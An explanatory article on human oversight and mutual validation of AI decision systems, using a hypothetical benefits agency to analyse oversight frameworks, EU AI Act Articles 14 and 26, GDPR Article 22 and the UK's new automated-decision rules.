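# Human oversight and mutual validation of AI systems: what governance rules require and whether they can be enforced

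## What human oversight and mutual validation mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organisation assigns people to monitor the system in use and intervene when it risks doing harm. In mutual validation, people verify what the system produces, and the system checks what people enter or decide. European Union law requires human oversight of some systems, and some researchers recommend mutual validation as well. Both are intended to make work shared between people and AI trustworthy.

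An imaginary benefits agency receives 1,000 applications a day. Its AI system recommends granting or refusing the benefit for each one, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Some of the 50 would refuse people who qualify and others would grant the benefit to people who do not, but nothing on the screen shows which recommendations are wrong. The agency therefore employs reviewers to check them. A reviewer's decision to reject or change a recommendation is called an override, and it can also be right or wrong. A reviewer who picked 50 applications at random and reversed the recommendation on each would, on average, correct two or three errors and create 47 or 48 new ones.

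Validation on its own means checking that a system, an output or a decision is right for its intended use. The agency can validate a single recommendation, a single reviewer's decision, or the whole system before launch, for example by asking whether one error in twenty is acceptable when people's rent depends on it. Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence of passing the others.

### Mutual validation and the claim made for it

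*The Human-AI Handshake Framework* (Pyae, 2025) describes mutual validation as a continuous loop in which the system validates human inputs and people verify the system's outputs. It is one of five two-way exchanges that Pyae treats as the basis of a partnership between people and AI, along with information exchange, mutual learning, feedback and capability augmentation. Pyae still calls the AI a "partner-like tool" and leaves responsibility and the final decision with the person. At the agency, the system might flag a typed income that does not match the payroll record, or prompt a reviewer to look again at a refusal, but it could not reverse her decision.

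Prompting a reviewer to look again can backfire, a problem Pyae does not discuss. Suppose the reviewer correctly overrides one of the 50 wrong recommendations. If the system tests her decision against its own recommendation, it will flag her correction as a mistake, in exactly the cases where her judgment is useful. A useful check on reviewers has to draw on something other than the output they are reviewing, such as a payroll record or a separate calculation of the entitlement.

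Pyae's examples of validation all show people checking AI, so they do not help much to explain mutual validation. Clinicians confirm AI-generated diagnoses, and programmers review code suggested by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Even Grammarly, which corrects people's writing, appears as a tool whose output the user must verify.

Pyae built the framework from a literature review, not an experiment, and refined it with comments from AI researchers and practitioners. Pyae then compared it with existing tools and found that they fit it only partly, mainly because they do not keep learning from their users. The work leaves interviews, surveys and trials in real settings for future research.

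Pyae claims in a single sentence that governance frameworks that promote mutual validation strengthen ethical and reliable collaboration and reinforce human oversight and trustworthiness. Neither of the two works Pyae cites gives this claim much support.

*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) reports what 26 specialists agreed on after questionnaires, online discussion and a one-day meeting. It recommends independent certification of AI products, audit trails, records of whom developers consulted, and outside oversight, so that no company may "mark its own homework". These recommendations have outsiders check companies and their systems, and do not include AI systems checking people. Expert agreement that audits are desirable does not show what they achieve. One table in the paper, adapted from earlier work, covers the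 case in which the AI interprets the situation and chooses the decision while a person keeps only the authority to execute it. Unless the system is transparent, that person does not understand the rationale and may be overloaded by the complexity of the case. A reviewer at the agency who merely signs is in roughly that position.

The other work, *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, 2023), often uses "mutual" to describe trust, interdependence and reciprocity between stakeholders, meaning groups of people. This perspective article argues that public administrations should bring citizens and other affected parties into decisions about AI, and it openly assumes that doing so would increase trust. Its most concrete evidence concerns vTaiwan, a public consultation process on digital legislation that had taken up 26 national issues by 2018, more than 80% of which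 led to decisive government action. This is some evidence that consultation can lead a government to act, but it has no bearing on whether a reviewer and an AI system can catch each other's mistakes.

So Pyae's governance claim gets no evidence from its own references. It may still be true. As it stands, however, it bundles together four claims that could turn out differently:

1. People can catch the system's errors. At the agency, reviewers would have to find a good share of the 50 wrong recommendations without spoiling many of the 950 sound ones. The agency can test this with seeded errors, cases with a known wrong output that it places in the workflow to see whether anyone notices.
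2. The system can catch people's errors, such as a mistyped income or a mistaken override. The test is how many of its flags turn out to be justified, and how many errors pass without a flag.
3. Rules can make both kinds of checking happen. A statute can order a review, but an inspector then needs some way to tell a review from a click.
4. The result deserves trust.

The fourth claim is about trustworthiness, which is easy to confuse with trust. Trust is a person's readiness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is whatever makes that thing sensible to rely on. Applicants might trust the agency because its letters mention a human reviewer, even if the reviewer spent four seconds on the file, or distrust a sound process after one bad headline. Pyae credits validation with producing both trust and trustworthiness, without separating them. Sigfrids and colleagues write mostly about how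 to build trust, but they also list what a trustworthy system demands: technical robustness, explainability, transparency, traceability and accountability. A survey of applicants would measure only their trust. Judging whether the agency's decisions deserve that trust requires looking at error rates, records and what happens on appeal.

### Human oversight as a layer around the task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more workable account of human oversight. A group of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers developed it from a 2025 seminar, in part as a response to regulation, notably Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems (those in the categories to which the Act attaches its main duties). They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the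 risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Under that definition, oversight must be "deliberate", so a colleague who happens to notice an odd refusal doesn't count. The organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Because the measure of effectiveness is harm, a signature or a job title doesn't prove that oversight is effective. The agency could have a reviewer's name on all 1,000 decisions and still send out the same 50 errors.

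Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, any people who do the task with it, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer consists of the oversight work, the people who do it, their organisation, and, optionally, supporting technology. Their running example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist who uses the tool belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance belong to the oversight layer. Software that records diagnoses for audit or flags possible misdiagnoses also belongs to the oversight layer, and it is the closest thing in their framework to a machine check on people.

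One person may fill several of the roles in these layers. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output is both user and overseer at that moment.

The oversight layer usually needs to be divided again, into at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do damage, such as when a reviewer at the agency corrects a wrong refusal. Systemic oversight covers many cases. An analyst might find that wrong refusals cluster among self-employed applicants, which a reviewer working file by file would probably miss, and have the system retrained. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, such as when a compliance officer uses complaints to insist on that retraining. The parts depend on one another, since a reviewer who keeps seeing the same error can do little about its cause except report it.

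In each part, people repeat the same loop: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and monitor the effects. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the overseer and she notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action would help. Much of this is outside her control. For example, even a diligent reviewer will not find the missing payslip if it never reached the file.

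Gaube and colleagues then distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the agency's system went down one morning, its staff would need to know enough about the pending files to carry on. The second is error detection, in which people identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which people intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

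Reviewers can catch most of a system's errors and still increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that 50 of the system's 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 30 of those but wrongly override 40 of the 950 sound ones. The agency then issues 20 + 40 = 60 wrong decisions a day, compared with 50 without review. If the reviewers catch the same 30 but wrongly override only 10, the total falls to 30. In general, if they catch *c* errors and wrongly override *w* sound recommendations, the number of wrong decisions is 50 − *c* + *w*, so review reduces it only when *c* is larger than *w*. For synergy, the total must also be lower than the number the reviewers would get wrong if they decided all 1,000 applications without the system. This count is still too simple because it treats every error alike, and a wrongful refusal that makes a family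 lose its home may well do more harm than several wrongful grants.

Like Pyae's, this is a conceptual framework. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on it by filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would blur between two designated overseers. This suggests that the template helps people plan, but it does not show that oversight planned this way reduces harm. The team itself warns of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and sometimes scapegoats them afterwards.

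### In the loop and on the loop

The agency still has to decide what happens when a reviewer does nothing. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Their causal test is whether the system would still produce decisions without the person.

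The test separates arrangements that look almost identical. A system that acts once a person approves and one that gives a person limited time to veto are adjacent levels on an established scale of automation. But if the reviewer is ill for a day, the agency has 1,000 undecided applications under the approval rule, whereas under the veto rule it sends out 1,000 decisions, including all 50 errors.

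A person on the loop can also act at different times. A reviewer who can stop a decision before it takes effect, even one held overnight, can still protect that applicant from a mistake, while someone who reads last week's decisions can only improve future ones. A person can also set limits in advance, for instance by barring the system from refusing a certain kind of application. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may remain workable for AI systems that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to correct each action.

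A gate requires a person to sign off on every decision, but it is not necessarily the safe choice, because a compulsory sign-off still counts as a gate when it has become routine. The legal test for whether the person truly took part in the decision, or approved it as a formality, is known as meaningful human involvement. Baum and Laux go further and argue that the human oversight legislation demands is on the loop, meaning that it requires someone outside the normal course of the decision who is prepared and able to correct it. On that view, a reviewer who approves every application is part of the process that needs overseeing. They accept that one person may hold both roles, as the radiologist does, but they treat the combination as a problem that designers have to solve.

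Two reviewers can hold the same position in the process but reach their judgments differently. A reviewer who reads the application and forms a view before looking at the recommendation offers an independent check. One who relies on the system's summary and highlights does not, because they shape her view of the application. Automation bias, which Ozmen Garibay and colleagues describe as over-trust in automated decisions, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. At the agency, a reviewer sees an average of 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, so accepting whatever appears on the screen will nearly always look like good judgment.

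Responsibility for human oversight and validation is usually split between two organisations, which EU law calls the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional activity. If an agency buys its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An agency that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name could be both. In the ordinary case, the agency's reviewers can override a recommendation but cannot retrain the model or redesign the screen. The company can do both, but it is not present when they review a case.

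## Finding which duties apply in the European Union

Two European Union laws are relevant to an agency like the one in the example. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them, and its Article 14 contains the main rule on human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data. Since 2018 it has restricted fully automated decisions about people, whether or not those decisions use AI. Neither law overrides the other, so the agency may have to satisfy both. It has to determine whether its system is high-risk and, if so, who has which duties and when those duties begin. It also has to determine what it must do until then.

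### Whether the system is high-risk

The software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires it to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Much automated decision-making software does not do this. If the agency ran a program that applied fixed income limits written by its own staff, the AI Act might not cover it, though the GDPR still could.

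An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside conformity assessment under product safety law. Or its use can fall under Annex III of the AI Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and public benefits.

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, on behalf of a public authority. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a system very close to the agency's, which analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler, and classify it as high-risk. The agency's system would still fall under point 5(a) if a private contractor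 did the work, because the contractor would be acting for the authority.

Having a person make the final decision does not change how the agency's system is classified. According to the European Commission, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer does not alter. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is sensible, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. If employing a reviewer removed that status, it would also remove the duty to make the review effective.

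There is a narrower way out. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does one of four limited jobs:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type or finding duplicates.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
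4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The agency's system does none of these. It recommends an outcome in an individual case, and in the European Commission's view a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role" and so cannot count as preparation. The provider has to classify the system before anyone has used it, when nobody knows how good the reviewers will be, so it is reasonable to assume that the recommendation will influence the decision. "Decisive" is still too strong a word for what happens in every office, since a good reviewer rejects some recommendations.

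In its examples, the Commission draws the line between supplying facts and judging a case. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt. A chatbot that answers her legal questions about the applicant's claim is high-risk, even though she remains responsible for the decision. A tool that flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a claim. The line depends more on the type of task than on the possible harm, since a wrong age could cause someone to lose a benefit, just as wrong legal advice could. In the age example, the Commission relies partly on the case handler's duty to check the information. Human review can therefore help a provider show that a task is narrow, but it cannot exempt a system that evaluates the claim.

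A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, health or reliability. If the agency's software predicted which applicants were likely to misreport their income, that profiling alone would make it high-risk.

The exemptions for improving completed work and for detecting patterns matter to mutual validation because both can cover software that checks people. The European Commission's examples are a tool that flags errors or contradictions in finished human work and a tool that compares officials' past eligibility checks with earlier patterns for quality assurance. The agency could therefore run a checker on its reviewers without the checker being high-risk if it meets the conditions of the exemption it relies on. A tool exempted for improving completed work may not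 materially change the result, and one exempted for detecting deviations from patterns may not profile the staff. For example, the Commission withholds the exemption from a recruitment tool that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while it looks for departures from past hiring decisions.

To stay exempt, the checker must also be separate from the system that recommends outcomes. The Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, and any exemption for one of them lapses. A checker built into the recommendation software would therefore probably fall under the high-risk rules too.

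A prompt that asks a reviewer to reconsider a refusal before it is sent is harder to classify. Once she has completed her assessment, software may flag that it departs from earlier decisions and leave her to reconsider. If the prompt recommends granting the benefit, the software is proposing an outcome in a live case, which makes the argument for an exemption much weaker.

The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, and national market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. The European Commission derives a system's intended purpose from its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation together. A provider that promotes a general-purpose assistant for deciding benefit claims therefore cannot rely on a line in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses. An agency that uses a general chatbot to judge claims changes the chatbot's intended purpose,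 and Article 25 then places the provider's duties on the agency, even if it did not intend to become a provider.

The guidelines are not yet final. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The agency has little reason to wait for them, though, because Annex III itself lists what its system does.

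### What Article 14 requires of the system

For a high-risk system, the next step is to read Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page presents the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The article's five paragraphs deal mostly with how the provider designs the system and hands it over.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. If the screen shows a refusal and hides the income figures behind it, the provider has a problem under paragraph 1, however carefully the reviewer works.

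Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes risks from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider might foresee that a busy agency will replace reviewers with a tool meant to support them.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The company could program the system to hold every refusal until a reviewer opens the supporting documents. It could instead instruct the agency to have a second person examine refusals in certain cases. Even then, the provider must identify the measure before it supplies the system.

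Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable the assigned reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. *Understand and monitor the system.* Reviewers must be able to grasp its capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies or unexpected performance. If the system makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants, they need some way to know it.
2. *Remain aware of automation bias.* The Act singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly the agency's arrangement.
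3. *Interpret the output correctly.* If the screen shows "92" beside a refusal, a reviewer has to know whether this is a probability, a rank or a score on some other scale.
4. *Decline to follow the system.* In any particular case, she must be able to leave it unused or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. *Intervene or stop it.* A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. At the agency, unfinished applications should presumably wait for a person and not turn into refusals.

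All five are abilities. A company can give a reviewer a clear screen and a working override button, but Article 14 does not oblige her to press the button when a recommendation is wrong, or even to open every file before a decision goes out. The duty concerning automation bias is especially modest, because a reviewer who knows about the tendency may still accept a wrong refusal. This wording supports Baum and Laux's view that human oversight in legislation is on the loop.

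Article 14 requires that people be able to check the system, but it does not require the system to check people. An agency that wants mutual validation would have to add those checks voluntarily, and do so carefully, because they could make it harder for reviewers to override the system. If a reviewer needs three confirmations and a manager's permission to reverse a recommendation, she has the formal power to override it, but it is doubtful that the system "enables" her to do so.

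### The two-person rule

Paragraph 5 is much more specific than the other four. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

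How much protection this gives depends heavily on whether the two people check the match "separately". Suppose, hypothetically, that each person detects 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a false match only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% for one person. However, both will confirm a true match only about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for one person. If the second person can see that the first has already approved the match, much of the added protection may disappear.

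The requirement for a second check has a broad exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception removes the second check in some of the places where it might be most valuable. Article 14 leaves the judgment of proportionality to those other laws and sets no threshold for it.

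None of this applies to the benefits agency unless it identifies applicants remotely by their biometric data. Its system may be high-risk, but Article 14 does not require two reviewers for an ordinary refusal.

### What the agency must do itself

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The agency must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it operates. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

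If the agency has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Article 26 also requires it to keep the system's logs and to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

The division of labour looks like this:

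| Matter | The software company, as provider | The agency, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and controls | Designs them so that reviewers can understand, override and stop the system | Uses them according to the instructions |
| Oversight measures | Builds them in or specifies them for the agency | Carries out the measures left to it |
| Reviewers | Supplies what they need to understand the system's limits | Chooses and trains them, and gives them authority and support |
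| Problems in use | Receives the agency's reports and corrects the system | Monitors, reports risks and suspends use |
| Applicants | Has no direct contact in the ordinary case | Informs them that it uses the system |

Although this division is clear on paper, each side depends on the other. Suppose the company's instructions tell reviewers to compare every refusal with the applicant's payslips. If the agency has ten reviewers who each work seven hours, they have 4.2 minutes for each of the 1,000 daily applications, before subtracting breaks or telephone calls. The company can show that it specified a sound measure, and the agency can show that it appointed trained people, but neither is clearly responsible for whether the reviewers can do the work in that time. Article 26 does not mention time, although "necessary support" could include it.

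Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. This is useful because an agency knows its caseload better than a software company does. But the agency must still follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the authority to reverse a recommendation.

### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, these duties would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

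The rules for Annex III systems, including the agency's, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged by the postponement.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement, such as a design that people can effectively oversee, into detailed specifications. A system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first of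 these standards, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including the work on human oversight, were still in development.

The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to when such supporting measures were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties begin on 2 December 2027 even if there is still no harmonised standard on human oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. A company designing a review screen now must work out for itself what effective oversight requires, and it cannot yet claim the presumption of conformity for its design.

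The date the agency launches its system also affects which duties apply. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant application date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, however, the European Commission says providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

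If the agency puts its system into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it could operate the system for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply, whereas they would apply immediately if it launched the same system a month later. An agency that is unsure whether its reviewers can catch errors would do better to find out before launching, but the transitional rule gives it an incentive to launch early.

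### What the GDPR already requires

The agency has legal duties even before the high-risk rules apply. According to Legal 500, the AI Act's duty to ensure AI literacy has applied since February 2025, so staff who use AI systems already need an appropriate understanding of how those systems work. For individual decisions, the more important rule is Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention,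 express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

A benefits agency would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, because it does not pay benefits under a contract and people who need rent money cannot easily withhold consent. If no law authorises fully automated refusals, the agency has to show that a person really takes part in the decision to refuse.

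The Article 29 Working Party, the group of data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, set out the test for this in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. The guidelines require oversight to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

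This is the core of meaningful human involvement, and an agency can fail to achieve it without intending to deceive anyone. If a reviewer handles 100 files a day and overrides nothing for 20 working days, then at the agency's error rate she has let about 100 wrong recommendations stand. She may have the right qualifications and the authority to change decisions, but the agency would struggle to argue that she influenced the results.

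The Court of Justice broadened the reach of Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sends this score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data was behind the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

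The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score was produced, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

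The benefits agency's case is similar to the lender's but not identical, because the judgment concerned two organisations and a contract. If the software company calculates a score on its own computers and sends it to the agency, the Court's reasoning seems to apply fairly well, although a benefit is not a contract. If the agency runs the software itself, one organisation both produces the recommendation and answers for the decision, so the gap that troubled the Court is much smaller. The outcome then depends mostly on the token-gesture test.

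It is also unclear how to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. How often a reviewer agrees with the system is a poor measure. If 95% of the recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer who works out each case from the documents will agree with 95% of them, while a colleague who approves everything will agree with 100%. They differ only in the cases the system gets wrong. An agency would learn more from knowing what each reviewer would have done if the system had recommended the opposite, but it cannot work that out from the agreement rate alone.

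The existing Article 22 still applies, but changes are under discussion. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would replace the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may take one. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This clarification would help lenders more than benefits agencies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

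### How the two laws differ

An organisation can pass the GDPR test and fail the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, or the reverse. The GDPR test is whether a person took part in the decision, while the Article 14 test is whether a person could oversee the system effectively.

Suppose the company supplies a review screen with clear explanations and an easy override, but the agency's reviewer approves each file in four seconds. The company may well have met Article 14. The agency's decisions are still likely to count as solely automated under the GDPR. If the reviewer lacks training or support, the agency will also breach Article 26 once it applies.

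Now suppose that the screen is confusing and has no stop function, but the reviewer works out every entitlement from the original documents before she opens the recommendation. She takes a full part in each decision, so there is no problem under Article 22. But the company has still supplied a system that people cannot properly oversee. If the system started losing documents or misreading a new form, she could correct her own files but could not stop it.

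Passing both tests is weak evidence of accuracy, because a competent reviewer with full authority and a well-designed screen can consider every document and still agree with a plausible mistake. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires her to catch a minimum share of the 50 daily errors.

The AI Act and the GDPR differ most when a person is on the loop. The agency might hold each decision overnight so that reviewers can stop any they doubt, then send out the rest in the morning. With good monitoring and a reliable way to intervene, this could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. But if a refusal goes out without anyone opening the file, no person took part in that decision, even though reviewers could have stopped it, and it is lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

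## Finding which duties apply elsewhere

Having a human reviewer can take the agency's decisions out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take the agency's system out of the EU AI Act. The United Kingdom's special rules on automated decisions likewise stop applying once a person genuinely takes part, whereas US federal agencies keep their duties whether or not a person does. An organisation therefore has more to gain from claiming to have a reviewer under the British rules than under the American ones.

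### The United Kingdom's test

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They cover automated decisions whether or not the software uses AI.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test is now in the British statute, whereas the EU version comes from regulators' guidelines. The decision must also be significant, meaning it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Granting or refusing a benefit has a legal effect.

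The bigger change is to decisions made with no human involvement. Under the EU's Article 22, the agency could not refuse an applicant this way unless a contract, the applicant's consent or a specific law allowed it. In the United Kingdom it usually can, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give applicants information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

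The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that this removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. That is a fair description for most decisions. An applicant can still get a person to look at her case, but she has to ask, and the agency may already have refused her by then.

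The right still applies in part to special category data, such as information about health. Article 22B allows a solely automated decision to use such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency that ran the same software for housing benefit and disability benefit might therefore need only the safeguards for housing benefit, but a law authorising the decision for disability benefit.

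The Act does not define "meaningful". Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. The Secretary of State could use this power to exclude quick approvals or to accept some of them as meaningful.

A similar rule applies to law enforcement bodies, but only for decisions with adverse effects. They may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to a criminal investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. If the agency prosecuted benefit fraud under these rules, it might not have to tell a suspect that software had decided against him, but a person would have to review the decision.

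The intelligence services are subject to a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Suppose a reviewer could stop any decision overnight but never opens the file. The decision would be solely automated under the ordinary test, because she took no part, but it would not be entirely automated under the intelligence services' test, because she had an opportunity to stop it.

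### What the reviewer has to do

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has tried to explain what "meaningful" requires. (It formally became the Information Commission in autumn 2026, but the abbreviation is still in use.) Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists what the person involved should do or have:

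- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria every time she makes a decision about a person, and the organisation should record how she was involved. The ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If the agency's reviewers carefully examined 100 of the 1,000 daily files, the other 900 decisions would still be solely automated.

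The reviewer also has to act while she can still change the decision, before the agency applies it to the applicant. Hearing complaints afterwards is one of the safeguards, but it does not change the status of the original decision. The ICO considers it irrelevant that people designed the system or typed in the data, since neither gives them control over a particular result.

The Act requires the agency to consider how far it reaches a decision through profiling. According to the ICO, this is because profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. For example, a reviewer can check a stated income of £900 against a payslip, but she may have nothing to check a "high" risk of misreporting against, even if she has full authority to disagree with it.

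Some automated results only carry out a decision that people have already made. If a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects a card is applying the shop's choice. A program that refuses everyone above a fixed income limit looks similar. The ICO treats automated benefit decisions as solely automated, but its example relies on profiling, so it does not settle whether a simple income rule would count.

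The ICO's clearest example of sufficient human involvement comes from employment. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example shows that a human decision can rely on automated data. It is less useful for an agency with 1,000 files a day, because lateness is easy to verify and the example does not specify how closely the manager must review the data.

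The guidance is not settled either, although the Act binds the agency regardless. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and its *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. On 9 November, The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the ICO's statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

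### The incentive to claim a reviewer

Under the UK rules, organisations can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision, in which case the rules on automated decisions do not apply, or automate the decisions and provide the required safeguards. It is cheaper, but unlawful, to automate the decisions, call the process human review and leave out the safeguards.

Hypothetical figures show the difference in staff time. The agency's ten reviewers have 70 working hours a day between them, and properly reviewing 1,000 files would take all of that time. Under full automation, if 5% of applicants asked for a person to intervene and each case took half an hour, the agency would need 25 hours a day, plus some time to inform people and handle their comments. If reviewers instead approved every recommendation in four seconds, they would need about 67 minutes in total.

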